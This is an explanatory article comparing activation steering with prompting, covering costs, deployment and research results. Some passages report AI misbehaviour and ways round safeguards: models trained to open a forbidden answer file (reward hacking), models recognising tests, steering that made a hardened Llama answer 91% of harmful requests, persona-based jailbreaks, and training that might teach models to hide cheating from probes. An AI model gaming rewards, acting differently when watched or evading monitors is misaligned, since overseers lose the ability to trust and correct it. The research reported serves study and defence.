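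Steering towards "evaluation" made three of the four models talk more about being tested, but steering towards "real user" didn't consistently make them talk about it less. There was hardly any room for a reduction, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers already scored 0 without steering. At some strong settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers.

The experiment leaves testers' main question open because they need the second direction. What a model writes is also a poor guide to what it represents internally. For individual questions, the correlation between the internal signal and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. A steered model that doesn't mention a test may still represent the situation as a test. A more useful experiment would use a model that behaves measurably differently when it detects a test,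 and compare how the vector and the plain sentence affect that behaviour.

### Pushing a model towards and away from honesty

The largest reported advantage over prompting comes from AntiPaSTO, a method its developer described in a comment on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. AntiPaSTO learns an adjustable change to the model's weights, so it isn't strictly activation steering. But like steering, it has a coefficient that the operator can make positive or negative, and its developer trains it on differences between activations.

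Training uses 800 pairs of short prompts that differ in one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", and doesn't require anyone to rate outputs. Gradient descent searches for a change that moves the activations one way when the coefficient is positive and the opposite way when it is negative. Penalties discourage incoherent text and changes that only make the model more confident in its original answer.

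The developer then tested the method on 1,360 moral dilemmas that were not in the training data. In one, a person must decide whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for personal projects, so honesty conflicts with loyalty. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO had a "steering F1" of 31.2, against 4.5 for prompting and 0 for a difference-in-means vector.

This score measures how precisely a method changes yes-or-no answers. A method gains credit for reversing answers in the intended direction on questions where honesty matters. It loses credit for reversing them in the wrong direction, and for changing answers to unrelated questions, such as maths problems. The components show where the gap came from:

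| Method | Intended reversals | Wrong reversals | Changes to unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Prompting | 10.0% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Difference in means | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting the wrong reversals from the intended ones leaves 28.0 points for AntiPaSTO and 8.7 for prompting, a ratio of about three. The ratio between the F1 scores is nearly seven because the prompt also changed many unrelated answers.

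Prompting did badly for several reasons. The prompt was little more than an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the model was very small. Half of the task was to make the model dishonest. Safety training teaches models to resist this, so the prompted model often refused or commented on its assigned role, whereas AntiPaSTO simply changed the answer. An instruction to be honest also doesn't tell a model how to weigh honesty against loyalty, and a longer prompt could have said that honesty should come first.

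On Gemma-3-12B, AntiPaSTO scored 43.9, which the developer reports as 2.5 times the score for prompting. Prompting therefore scored about 17.6, almost four times its score on the 1B model. AntiPaSTO needed extra searching for good settings on larger models. The developer also reports that scores vary by 5 to 7 points depending on the random starting point, and that honesty is the only value tested so far.

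Few operators want a dishonest assistant, so the refusals matter little for ordinary products, but they matter more for auditing. An auditor checking whether a model's honesty is genuine might want to push it towards honesty and then dishonesty and compare the answers. Prompting works poorly for this if the model refuses to act dishonestly.

### Evidence that larger models are harder to steer

Steering might stop working on behaviour it can change today as models grow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* forecasts that steering will fail, based partly on a quick and very small Gemma 3 experiment that the author had Claude run. The first question was "What type of bird is a caracara?", and the aim was to make the model answer "owl" instead of the correct answer, falcon.

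The vector was the difference between the activations for the last word in "The caracara is an owl" and in "The caracara is a hawk". At each steering strength, the author recorded how many answers contained the word "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model got wrong. A strength counted as usable if the model gave the false answer and could still write code. The range of usable strengths was smaller for larger models. The largest models had no usable strength because they became incoherent before they said "owl".

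Two more questions, one about Canberra and Sydney and one about Mercury and Venus, gave the same pattern in the three smallest models. So the evidence consists of three questions, each with a vector made from one pair of words. The first vector also seems poorly chosen, because it pushes the model away from "hawk" when an unsteered model that knows the answer would say "falcon" anyway. The vectors for the other two questions did push against the correct answer.

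The author thought a well-known fact might be harder to override than an uncertain inference, such as whether a conversation is a test. One commenter wondered whether Google's safety training had made the open Gemma models resistant to simple steering. The author thought this was unlikely, because Google releases Gemma partly for this kind of research.

In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, steering towards "evaluation" raised the judge's average score by up to about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B but only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The questions really did come from a test, so the vector wasn't pushing the models towards a falsehood. The larger model still moved less, which suggests that false facts aren't the whole explanation. But this is a single pair of models from one family, and the score depends on what they mention.

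### Evidence that larger models are easier to steer

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 512 concepts in three Llama models and found that newer and larger models were more steerable, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The study didn't cover closed commercial models.

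The first version of the work, by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, explains the method. It begins with prompts labelled according to whether they contain a concept, and as few as 64 can be enough. At each layer, a *recursive feature machine* learns a function f that predicts the label from the activation x. It then computes

M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest from x. The matrix M combines these directions over all the examples, and its main axis is the direction that affects the prediction most. The machine then refits f, giving more weight to differences along the directions that affected the prediction more, and repeats the process. The main axis of the final M is the steering vector for that layer.

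For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and only the second helps to predict whether a text is Shakespearean. Every gradient and the resulting vector then point along the second number, however much the first varies between examples. A difference in means would also include any chance difference in the first number.

Beaglehole and colleagues add these vectors at every layer and every token. They steered models towards poetic English, particular programming languages and scientific subjects, and combined several concepts by summing their vectors. They report that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of the same concepts.

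Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, a co-author of the paper, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to." That may be true of behaviour a model refuses when asked, such as giving harmful answers. The claim is much less convincing for Shakespearean English or a programming language, which users can get by asking.

### How the results could both be right

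The two experiments differ in many ways. The Gemma experiment was an attempt to replace a fact that the model had learned, whereas most of the concepts that Beaglehole and colleagues describe are styles, subjects or attitudes, which a model can adopt without contradicting anything it has learned. A larger model may have learned facts more firmly and also be better at writing like Shakespeare, so it could be harder to steer in the first task and easier in the second.

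The steering methods could matter just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer involved in recalling a fact adds 1 to the lead of "falcon" over "owl". In a small model with four such layers, a vector that adds 6 in favour of "owl" at one layer outweighs their total of 4. In a larger model with twelve, the same vector is too weak, and making it strong enough to outweigh 12 might ruin the text. Adding 1.5 at each of the twelve layers gives 18 in favour of "owl", with a much smaller change at any one layer. Real layers interact in more complicated ways, but the example shows how a method that edits every layer could keep working in a model where a single edit fails.

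Whether a concept can be steered can also depend on how the vector is computed. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares five methods, including difference in means and recursive feature machines, and reports that some concepts that appear unsteerable with one method can be steered with another. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model resists steering unless the researchers have tried more than one method.

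The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of training. In the *Science* finding, the larger models were also newer, and three models are too few to tell which difference mattered. In the Olmo models, the effect of steering grew with each stage of training after the base model. AntiPaSTO's developer reports that safety training made models harder to steer, whereas training for reasoning did not. A much better test than either experiment would be to try both methods on both kinds of task, in several sizes of one model family with the same training.

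### Recovery and detection

A model can also begin to follow a steering vector and then correct itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested this in five models from the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families, using steering that distracted them from the question. In one example, the distracted part of the answer scored 0 out of 100, and the part after the model corrected itself scored 75.

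Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt at the question in 7.4% of its answers, compared with 1.1% or less for the other four models. Its rate of successful recovery was 3.8%, so about half of its new attempts succeeded if both figures are shares of all its answers. When the smaller models tried again, they improved their answers about as often, so the 70B model differed mainly in how often it tried again. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was due to its size, architecture or training.

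Prompting and fine-tuning both made models try to correct themselves more often, and larger models responded more strongly. A prompt can therefore counteract a steering vector as well as reinforce it. An operator who tells a model to check its answers and stay on topic while steering it towards something else may be weakening the vector's effect without realising it.

There is less evidence on whether models can detect steering, and *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* gives no detection rates. Detection would be a particular problem for safety testers. Steering is rare in ordinary use, so a model that noticed it would have good reason to suspect a test, even if the vector was meant to convince it that the user was real.

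## What each method costs to run and to set up

The cost of running each method needs to be compared separately from the cost of setting it up, because one can be low when the other is high. Supporters often present steering as the cheaper method, which could be true of only one of these costs.

### Checking Wu's estimate

In *On representation steering*, Wu compared the running costs on the assumption that every method controls the model equally well. Every token takes up the same space in the key-value cache, so the prompt's share of it is simply

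prompt tokens ÷ all tokens in the context

A 100-token prompt takes up 2.4% of the cache in a context of 4,096 tokens and 0.6% in one of 16,384. Wu concluded that a short steering prompt adds almost no overhead, since models now routinely work with thousands of tokens.

His figures for the extra computation are less reliable. They disagree with each other, and his own formula gives a third answer. These are the figures for a context of 16,384 tokens:

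| Source of the figure | 50-token prompt | 400-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's text | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Wu's table | 0.008% | 0.06% |
| Wu's formula, worked out | 0.014% | 0.11% |
| Corrected calculation | 0.12% | 1.0% |

The formula needs two corrections, one that raises the overhead and one that lowers it. Wu gives each key and value 64 numbers, which appears to count only one attention head. In a model of width 4,096 with full multi-head attention, the keys of all the heads together have 4,096 numbers per layer, and so do the values. He also leaves the MLP blocks out of the model's total computation, which overstates the prompt's share. With both corrections, the overhead is about a thousand times the figure in his text, but it is still only 1% for a 400-token prompt, so his conclusion about short prompts still holds.

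### The cost of 100 tokens

The corrected calculation uses a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number. Such a model has about 7 billion weights. Each prompt token leaves one key and one value in every layer:

2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes = 0.5 MiB

A 100-token prompt therefore needs 50 MiB of cache, while a steering vector for one layer needs 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 8 KiB. (On disk the order is reversed, because 100 tokens of English text take up only about 400 bytes.)

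For every token it generates, the model compares a query with the prompt's 100 keys and averages the 100 values:

2 × 4,096 × 100 × 32 ≈ 26 million multiply-adds

The full forward pass takes about 7 billion multiply-adds per token, because it uses each weight roughly once, so the prompt adds about 0.4%. That share is smaller in a long context, where the model also has to attend to everything else. Adding the steering vector takes 4,096 multiply-adds, which is negligible.

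Wu's estimate covers only the tokens that the model generates, but it also has to process the prompt first. Processing a 100-token prompt takes about 700 billion multiply-adds. If the user's question has 200 tokens and the answer 300, the rest of the request takes about 3.5 trillion, so the prompt adds 20%. It adds less than that to the response time, because chips process prompt tokens in parallel. If the server cached the prompt during an earlier request, it can skip this step, and the overhead falls back to about 0.4%. Caching therefore affects the overhead far more than the errors in Wu's formula do.

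Two common techniques also reduce the memory a prompt needs. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one set of keys and values. If 32 query heads share eight sets, the cache shrinks to a quarter of its size, although the number of multiply-adds stays the same. A server can keep one copy of a system prompt for all the conversations that begin with it. For 64 simultaneous conversations, a shared copy of the 100-token prompt takes 50 MiB, compared with 3.1 GiB for separate copies.

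Long prompts are a different matter:

| Prompt length | Cache, full attention | Cache, grouped-query attention | Extra computation per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 50 MiB | 12.5 MiB | 0.4% |
| 1,000 tokens | 500 MiB | 125 MiB | 4% |
| 10,000 tokens | 4.9 GiB | 1.2 GiB | 37% |

Prompts of several thousand tokens are common. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the definitions of its browser tools alone add about 6,600 tokens to a request. A steering vector can't replace text like this, because the model needs the exact name and format of each tool. The most expensive prompts tend to be full of such detail, while an instruction about tone, which a vector could replace, is usually short.

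### What providers charge for a repeated prompt

The large providers pass on part of the saving from caching to their customers. According to OpenAI, a request can reuse the cached opening of an earlier prompt only if it begins with exactly the same content. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a similar system. Both companies charge 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for the shortest period (five minutes at Anthropic, 30 at OpenAI) and 2.5% to 10% of the normal price to read it back on their recent models.

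Suppose a company sends the same 5,000-token system prompt with a million requests, or 5 billion tokens in all. At prices that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google listed in the second half of 2026, the system prompt would cost:

| Model | Normal price per million tokens | Cached price per million tokens | Total without caching | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40,000 | $1,000 |
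| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $500 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3,750 | $375 |

The last column assumes that nearly every request reads the prompt from the cache. If one request in a hundred had to store it again, the total for Opus 5.5 would rise from $1,000 to $1,240. Requests can miss the cache even when traffic is steady. OpenAI, for example, keeps cached prompts on individual machines and may send requests to another machine when traffic is heavy. Google also charges for storage, but less than $2 a month for a prompt of this length.

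Without caching, the system prompt would be the largest expense. A million 300-token answers from Opus 5.5 cost $6,000, six times as much as the cached prompt.

A vector would normally replace only part of such a prompt. If 100 of the 5,000 tokens describe the tone, those 100 tokens cost $20 per million requests on Opus 5.5 when the prompt is cached. A prompt containing only those 100 tokens would cost $400, because providers don't cache very short prompts. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens for its recent models, and AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives a minimum of 512 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

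This minimum has an odd consequence, which OpenAI points out to its customers. A prompt just under the limit can cost more than a longer one that qualifies for caching. With M as the minimum length, w and r as the prices of storing and reading relative to normal input, and N as the number of requests, padding the prompt to the minimum saves money once its original length exceeds

M × (r + (w − r) / N)

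At OpenAI's usual rates, this is about 220 tokens for ten requests and 102 for a million. An operator could fill the space with worked examples. This might improve control and reduce the bill, but the operator would need to test the longer prompt again.

These prices include any margin the provider adds, so they don't directly measure computing cost. An operator who wants to edit activations usually has to run an open model and pay for the hardware even when it is idle.

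Steering can also make caching less effective. If the operator steers the system prompt's tokens, the server can't reuse a cached copy of the prompt that it computed without the vector. An operator who switches between vectors would need a cached copy for each, or would have to steer only the tokens after the system prompt.

### Setting up a prompt and a vector

To set up a prompt, someone writes it, runs it on a sample of real inputs, reads the failures and revises it. A steering vector needs the same testing, plus contrasting examples and a search for a layer and a coefficient. *On representation steering* adds that vectors require extra files and have to be integrated into the software that runs the model.

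Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much searching this can take in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. They steered three small models (about 1.7 to 3 billion parameters) towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or sounding like a lawyer. For each concept, they generated 50 texts with the concept and 50 without it, then made one vector by difference in means and another by training a linear classifier. They tested the first at 45 strengths and the second at 18, using 50 prompts, which produced 1.4 million answers in total. A language model then labelled each answer as steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly.

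As the steering strength increased, the share of successful answers rose and then fell, as in Bas and Novak's experiments. Averaged over all strengths, it was 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. An operator would do better by avoiding the bad strengths, but finding them takes work because the useful range varied widely between concepts. For some concepts, a small increase took the steering from too weak to too strong. Steering toward surface features such as emojis and punctuation succeeded about half as often as steering toward broader styles, although surface features are among the easiest things to request in a prompt.

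Generating and labelling the answers took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each model and method, or about 540 GPU-hours. For difference in means, this is an affordable 3.6 GPU-hours per concept, but only for one layer of a small model. Trying five layers would take five times as many GPU-hours, and larger models would also need more. For a single behaviour, the time people spend preparing examples and reading answers probably costs more than the GPUs.

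### Predicting whether steering will work

Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid generating complete answers at strengths that were bound to fail. Their predictor, SteerBoost, works as follows:

1. The model generates the first six tokens of an answer with the vector added.
2. It processes the same tokens again without the vector, so that any difference in the activations comes from steering.
3. The program measures these differences at several tokens and layers, including how closely they point in the vector's direction.
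4. A set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, predicts whether the complete answer will be too weak, successful or too strong.

They scored the predictions with *macro-F1*. For each outcome, precision is the share of its predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of its actual cases that the predictor finds. These combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

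Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so a predictor can't do well by always guessing the most common outcome. SteerBoost scored about 0.7 on concepts not in its training data. It was best at recognising excessive steering, finding 87% to 93% of those cases, but it mistook 20% to 37% of successes for steering that was too weak. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens, so the outcome is often predictable almost as soon as the answer begins.

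To find a good strength for each prompt, the predictor then ranked the 45 strengths, and the model wrote complete answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

That comparison makes the saving look larger than it would be in practice. A simple search that starts with the weakest strength and stops at the first success needs only about 28% of the tokens. SteerBoost saves another 17 percentage points, or roughly 0.6 GPU-hours per concept. At that rate, it would have to help with about 900 new concepts to make up for the 540 GPU-hours used for its training data. A smaller training set might be enough, and the predictor partially transferred between the two steering methods, but the simple search is the better choice for an operator with a handful of behaviours.

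The guided search is also unsuitable for live requests. It chooses a strength separately for each prompt, which uses about five answers' worth of tokens (11% of 45 answers) and needs a judge to check the answers. Doing this for every request would take far more compute than adding a 100-token instruction.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a simpler check that needs no training. The check multiplies the steering direction by the unembedding matrix to see whether the direction favours the words the operator wants. The result correlated with how well different layers worked (0.63 to 0.92) and with how steerable different concepts were (0.86 to 0.91 across five models). The steerability analysis took about two hours per model on a single GPU. Because the check relies on target words, it probably suits topics better than traits such as tact, which have no obvious target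 word.

### Moving to a new model

An operator can use an old prompt with a new model immediately. The prompt still needs testing, but most of its text will usually remain useful. With a steering vector, the operator may be able to reuse only the contrasting texts, and has to repeat the computation and the search.

Steering coefficients tuned on one model are little help in choosing them for another. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, vectors from linear classifiers needed less than one-twentieth of the strength on the Llama model that they needed on the other two. HyperSteer and FLAS avoid a separate search for each concept, but each new model requires retraining their second network. Models also change quickly. Anthropic's price list, for example, already includes Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

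### When the saving would matter

Steering saves the most when one vector can replace thousands of tokens. This may be true of the Gemini trial, where the prompt contained 256 worked examples. If each example had 50 tokens, together they would have 12,800. In the 7-billion-weight model above, these would take up 6.25 GiB of cache and add 48% to the computation for each generated token. The vector would avoid nearly all of that, but in the trial it was 2.4 points less accurate than the examples. At the cached price of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the examples would cost $960 per million requests, so a business that needs the extra accuracy might well pay for them.

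Replacing a 100-token instruction with a steering vector saves enough to be worthwhile only at large scale. If computation is the bottleneck, the vector saves about 0.4% once the prompt is cached. It could save up to 5% if memory is the bottleneck, conversations average 2,000 tokens, and the server doesn't share the prompt between them. For an operator with ten GPUs, that is at most half a GPU, which is unlikely to pay for an engineer to build and maintain the vector. For an operator with a thousand, it is between 4 and 50 GPUs, which could justify the work if the vector controls the model as well as the prompt does. But a small drop in quality can cancel the saving. If the vector saves 0.4% but the operator has to regenerate one extra answer in a hundred, it would use more computation than it saved.

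## What deployed systems use

In late 2026, the large commercial providers let customers control models mainly through text. A customer of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can send a system prompt, add worked examples, and describe tools that the model may call, such as a search function. All of this enters the model's context as tokens. A few settings work outside the context. Temperature makes the choice of each token more or less random, and OpenAI has offered a "logit bias" that adds a number to a chosen token's final score. Logit bias is a little like steering, but it acts after the last layer, so it can make the word "bridge" more likely but can't make an answer more tactful. Some providers also sell fine-tuning for selected models. The customer uploads examples and can then use the retrained model, but doesn't receive its weights.

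None of these controls lets a customer read an activation or add a vector to one. Goedecke wrote that only OpenAI could find steering vectors for its GPT-5.5 model or offer them to users.

### Why providers don't accept activation edits

Secret weights are the most obvious obstacle to customers using activation steering. Customers can't record the activations needed to compute a vector when the model runs on someone else's servers. But a provider could compute the vectors itself and offer them as sliders, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why no such sliders exist.

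Batching makes steering harder to engineer. A server runs requests from many customers through the network together, because loading the weights from memory once for 64 requests is much faster than loading them 64 times. Adding one customer's steering vector to the whole batch would steer the other 63 conversations too, so the software has to keep a separate vector for each request. These vectors take little memory (64 vectors for one layer need 512 KiB in the 7-billion-weight model used earlier), but engineers have to add support for them to heavily optimised software and keep steered and unsteered caches separate.

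The safety risk is harder to remove. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, steering made a specially hardened Llama model answer 91% of harmful requests. A provider that accepted any vector would give customers a way around safety training. It can scan a prompt for harmful instructions, but it can't read a list of 4,096 numbers in the same way. Hewitt's results also suggest that testing a vector at one strength may not reveal what it does at another. Ready-made sliders would reduce this risk, though the provider would still have to test them in combination.

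The provider would also have to recompute and retest its sliders for each new model. All this work gives a provider that wants a friendlier model a reason to train one or write a sentence in the system prompt instead.

### System prompts in practice

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps and revises them between model releases. They give the model the current date and facts about Anthropic's products, and they contain guidance on formatting and sensitive subjects. Outside developers can compare versions to see what changed, or borrow from them when they write prompts for their own products. (The published prompts don't apply to customers who build on Claude through the programming interface.)

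The system prompt for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, told the model not to begin an answer by praising the user's question. Advocates of steering often propose controlling this trait, sycophancy, with a vector. Anthropic had shown a year earlier that it could steer a Claude model, so the instruction shows that the company still found prompting worth using for this trait. It doesn't show that Anthropic rejected steering, since the company may also have used other methods without publishing them.

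A system prompt is also easy to change badly. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning, so that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

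The failure resembled Golden Gate Claude in that a chatbot kept returning to one subject whether or not anyone had asked about it. A prompt can evidently produce the same kind of behavior that made steering famous. But the operator can find the fault more easily in a prompt, because an employee who reads it can see that a line about South Africa doesn't belong there, whereas a faulty vector looks much like a good one until somebody tests it. Publishing prompts lets outsiders make the same check, provided the company actually runs the text it publishes.

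### Steering outside the laboratory

Golden Gate Claude was available on Anthropic's website for about 24 hours in May 2024. When a user asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration showed that a commercial provider could serve a steered model to the public, but it avoided most of the obstacles above because everyone who chose the model received the same edit, Anthropic had made that edit itself, and nobody had to maintain it.

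Goodfire came closer to selling steering as a product. Its software kit let developers send requests to Llama models that Goodfire hosted, and turn sparse autoencoder features up or down. Hosted steering has therefore existed, though on models whose weights anyone could download. The kit's present status is unclear. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a November 2026 TIME article by Booth, reports that Goodfire rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, but doesn't mention a steering interface. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so they see value in working with activations, though it is unclear how much of that value comes from steering.

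Goodfire is still researching steering. Its paper *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* deals with concepts that don't lie along a straight line. The main example is the days of the week in Llama-3.1 8B, whose activations form a rough circle. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is near the centre of the circle, far from every day, while the midpoint of the curve is between Tuesday and Wednesday. In the demonstration, steering along the circle moved the model's predictions through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it predict tokens that weren't days at all. This supports the commenters who thought that better methods could follow the shapes in which models arrange their activations, although someone has to find the shape for each concept first.

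People who run open models themselves face fewer obstacles to steering. The popular program llama.cpp can load a steering vector from a file and add it at a chosen range of layers. DwarfStar 4, the tool with built-in steering that made Goedecke reconsider the method, is a stripped-down version of llama.cpp for a single model. Goedecke had tried extracting and amplifying features in an open model a few months earlier, "with mixed results." Hobbyists and companies with their own servers can therefore use steering, but the availability of these tools doesn't show how many do.

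### Activation capping

A fixed vector has side effects partly because it is added to every token, including tokens that need no correction. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that intervenes only when a model has moved too far from its normal character. This is probably the most serious proposal so far for steering a chatbot in everyday use. The work came out of the MATS research programme and a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

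The researchers first had models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role. They also collected answers from the model's ordinary assistant character. The *Assistant Axis* is a difference in means, the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average over the roles. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it nearly matched the main direction along which the roles differed.

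Requests for checklists, editing or technical explanations kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away from it, and they were then more likely to answer a harmful question (the correlations were around 0.4 to 0.5). The role also mattered, as models playing a demon did more harm than models playing an angel at a similar distance.

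*Activation capping* puts a lower limit on an activation's position along the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the limit. If v = (0, 1) and τ = 1, the activation (0.8, 0.4) has h · v = 0.4, so the minimum is −0.6 and the rule adds 0.6 along the axis to give (0.8, 1.0). The activation (0.8, 1.5) is already above the limit, so it stays the same. Unlike adding a fixed vector, the rule never adds more than is needed to reach τ.

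Lu and colleagues tested capping on the Qwen and Llama models. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their collected answers, and found that they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. On 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a different persona, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%.

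Capping had little effect on the models' abilities overall, and some settings slightly improved individual scores. Lu and colleagues tested instruction following with IFEval, knowledge with MMLU Pro, maths with GSM8K, and emotional intelligence with EQ-Bench, which they included because they suspected that capping might make the models colder. They apparently chose the layers and the limit using the same tests that they report, which tends to make results look a little better than they would on new tests. The limit was also close to the position of the average ordinary answer, so capping probably changes many harmless answers slightly as well as changing the dangerous ones a lot.

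They also replayed some long conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user came to believe that they were discovering a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. The unmodified Qwen model replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it responded more cautiously and didn't reinforce the belief. These are selected examples with simulated users, but a system prompt is poorly suited to this problem because its influence can fade as a conversation grows.

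Capping isn't ready for general deployment. The tested models were not the strongest available, and Lu and colleagues had turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. If ordinary answers in another language lie lower on the English axis, an English limit would push them up even when nothing is wrong. A company that serves customers in several languages would therefore have to calibrate and test the method for each one.

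There is no known report of a developer using activation capping in production. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues listed production use among the open challenges.

### Reading activations without changing them

Developers do use activations in production in another way. In its simplest form, a *probe* (a small classifier fitted to activations) computes

score = w · h + b

and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. The activation h goes on to the next layer unchanged. According to Booth, Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

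Anthropic's probes read activations without changing them, so they are not deployed steering, although a probe and a steering vector can use the same direction. The two methods carry very different risks. If a probe wrongly flags a harmless answer, the provider can send the answer to a second check or let it through, whereas a faulty steering vector has already changed the text. An operator can also run a new probe for weeks and compare its alarms with real cases before letting it block anything. These differences probably help explain why reading activations reached production sooner than changing them, though a provider that blocks an answer because of a probe is still controlling what users see.

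On 5 November 2026 Goodfire presented a method that uses probes during training. Developers often reward a model for a correct result regardless of how it got there, which can teach it to cheat, a problem known as "reward hacking". Goodfire's researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to look at it almost every time. The researchers then used a probe for reward hacking and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the probe fired.

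An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the model solves 40% of the puzzles honestly, and opening the file always gives the right answer. Cheating then earns 1 point per puzzle and honest solving averages 0.4, so training favours cheating. If the probe detects all cheating and the penalty is 2 points, cheating earns −1 and honest solving becomes the better strategy.

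In Goodfire's experiment, the penalty reduced cheating to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where a model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for one trained with it. The models were only about 1/300th the size of the largest current systems. Training could also teach a model to represent cheating in a way the probe doesn't detect, rather than to stop cheating. Goodfire's Thomas Fel told Booth that recalibrating the probe could make the pattern detectable again. Naomi Saphra of Boston University called the method a possible breakthrough, but said its usefulness would depend partly on whether the gains justified the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns.

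The training has changed the finished model's weights, so the model needs no edits while it runs. Knowledge about activations can therefore shape a deployed model without steering it during use.

### Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A result from the same month shows that steering can be built into a model's weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without using gradients. The Qwen model tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks.

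That description is misleading for the Qwen experiment. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that Astra read raw weights unaided only in experiments on tiny networks. To repair Qwen, Astra worked much as a human engineer would. It wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the method from Astra's published logs:

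1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that got stuck in a loop.
2. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracted. After scaling to a length of 1, this gave a "loop direction" u.
3. It chose 64 columns of the final MLP matrix in each of two layers, 15 and 19. The MLP's output is a sum of such columns, w₁, w₂ and so on, each multiplied by the activity of one hidden unit.
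4. It replaced each chosen column w with w − 6(u · w)u, so that a column that had pushed towards looping now pushed five times as hard against it.

The first two steps are the standard recipe for a difference-in-means vector. The rest stores the vector in the weights. If a column contributes 0.1 along u and its unit has an activity of 2, it used to add 0.2 in the looping direction. After the edit it contributes −0.5 per unit of activity and adds −1.0, a change of −1.2. Summed over all the edited columns, with a for the hidden units' activities, the edit changes the residual stream by

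(s · a) × u

where each entry of s is −6(u · w) for an edited column and zero for the others. The direction u is always the same, but the strength s · a differs from token to token.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues at UC San Diego reached the same conclusion in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (17 November 2026), and called Astra's edit a special case of context-dependent activation steering. The edit closely resembles PSR, which copies a prompt by computing a separate coefficient for each token. Wang and colleagues also improved on the edit by training the part that sets its strength while keeping its direction fixed.

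This weight change can reasonably be called steering because Astra got u by contrasting activations. Its form alone wouldn't justify the label, since any weight change of the form D = u × sᵀ shifts the output by (s · a)u, and the smallest kind of LoRA, which also has this form, isn't usually called steering. The choice of direction also mattered in Astra's tests, where removing the loop direction from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while a random direction raised it only to 12.5%.

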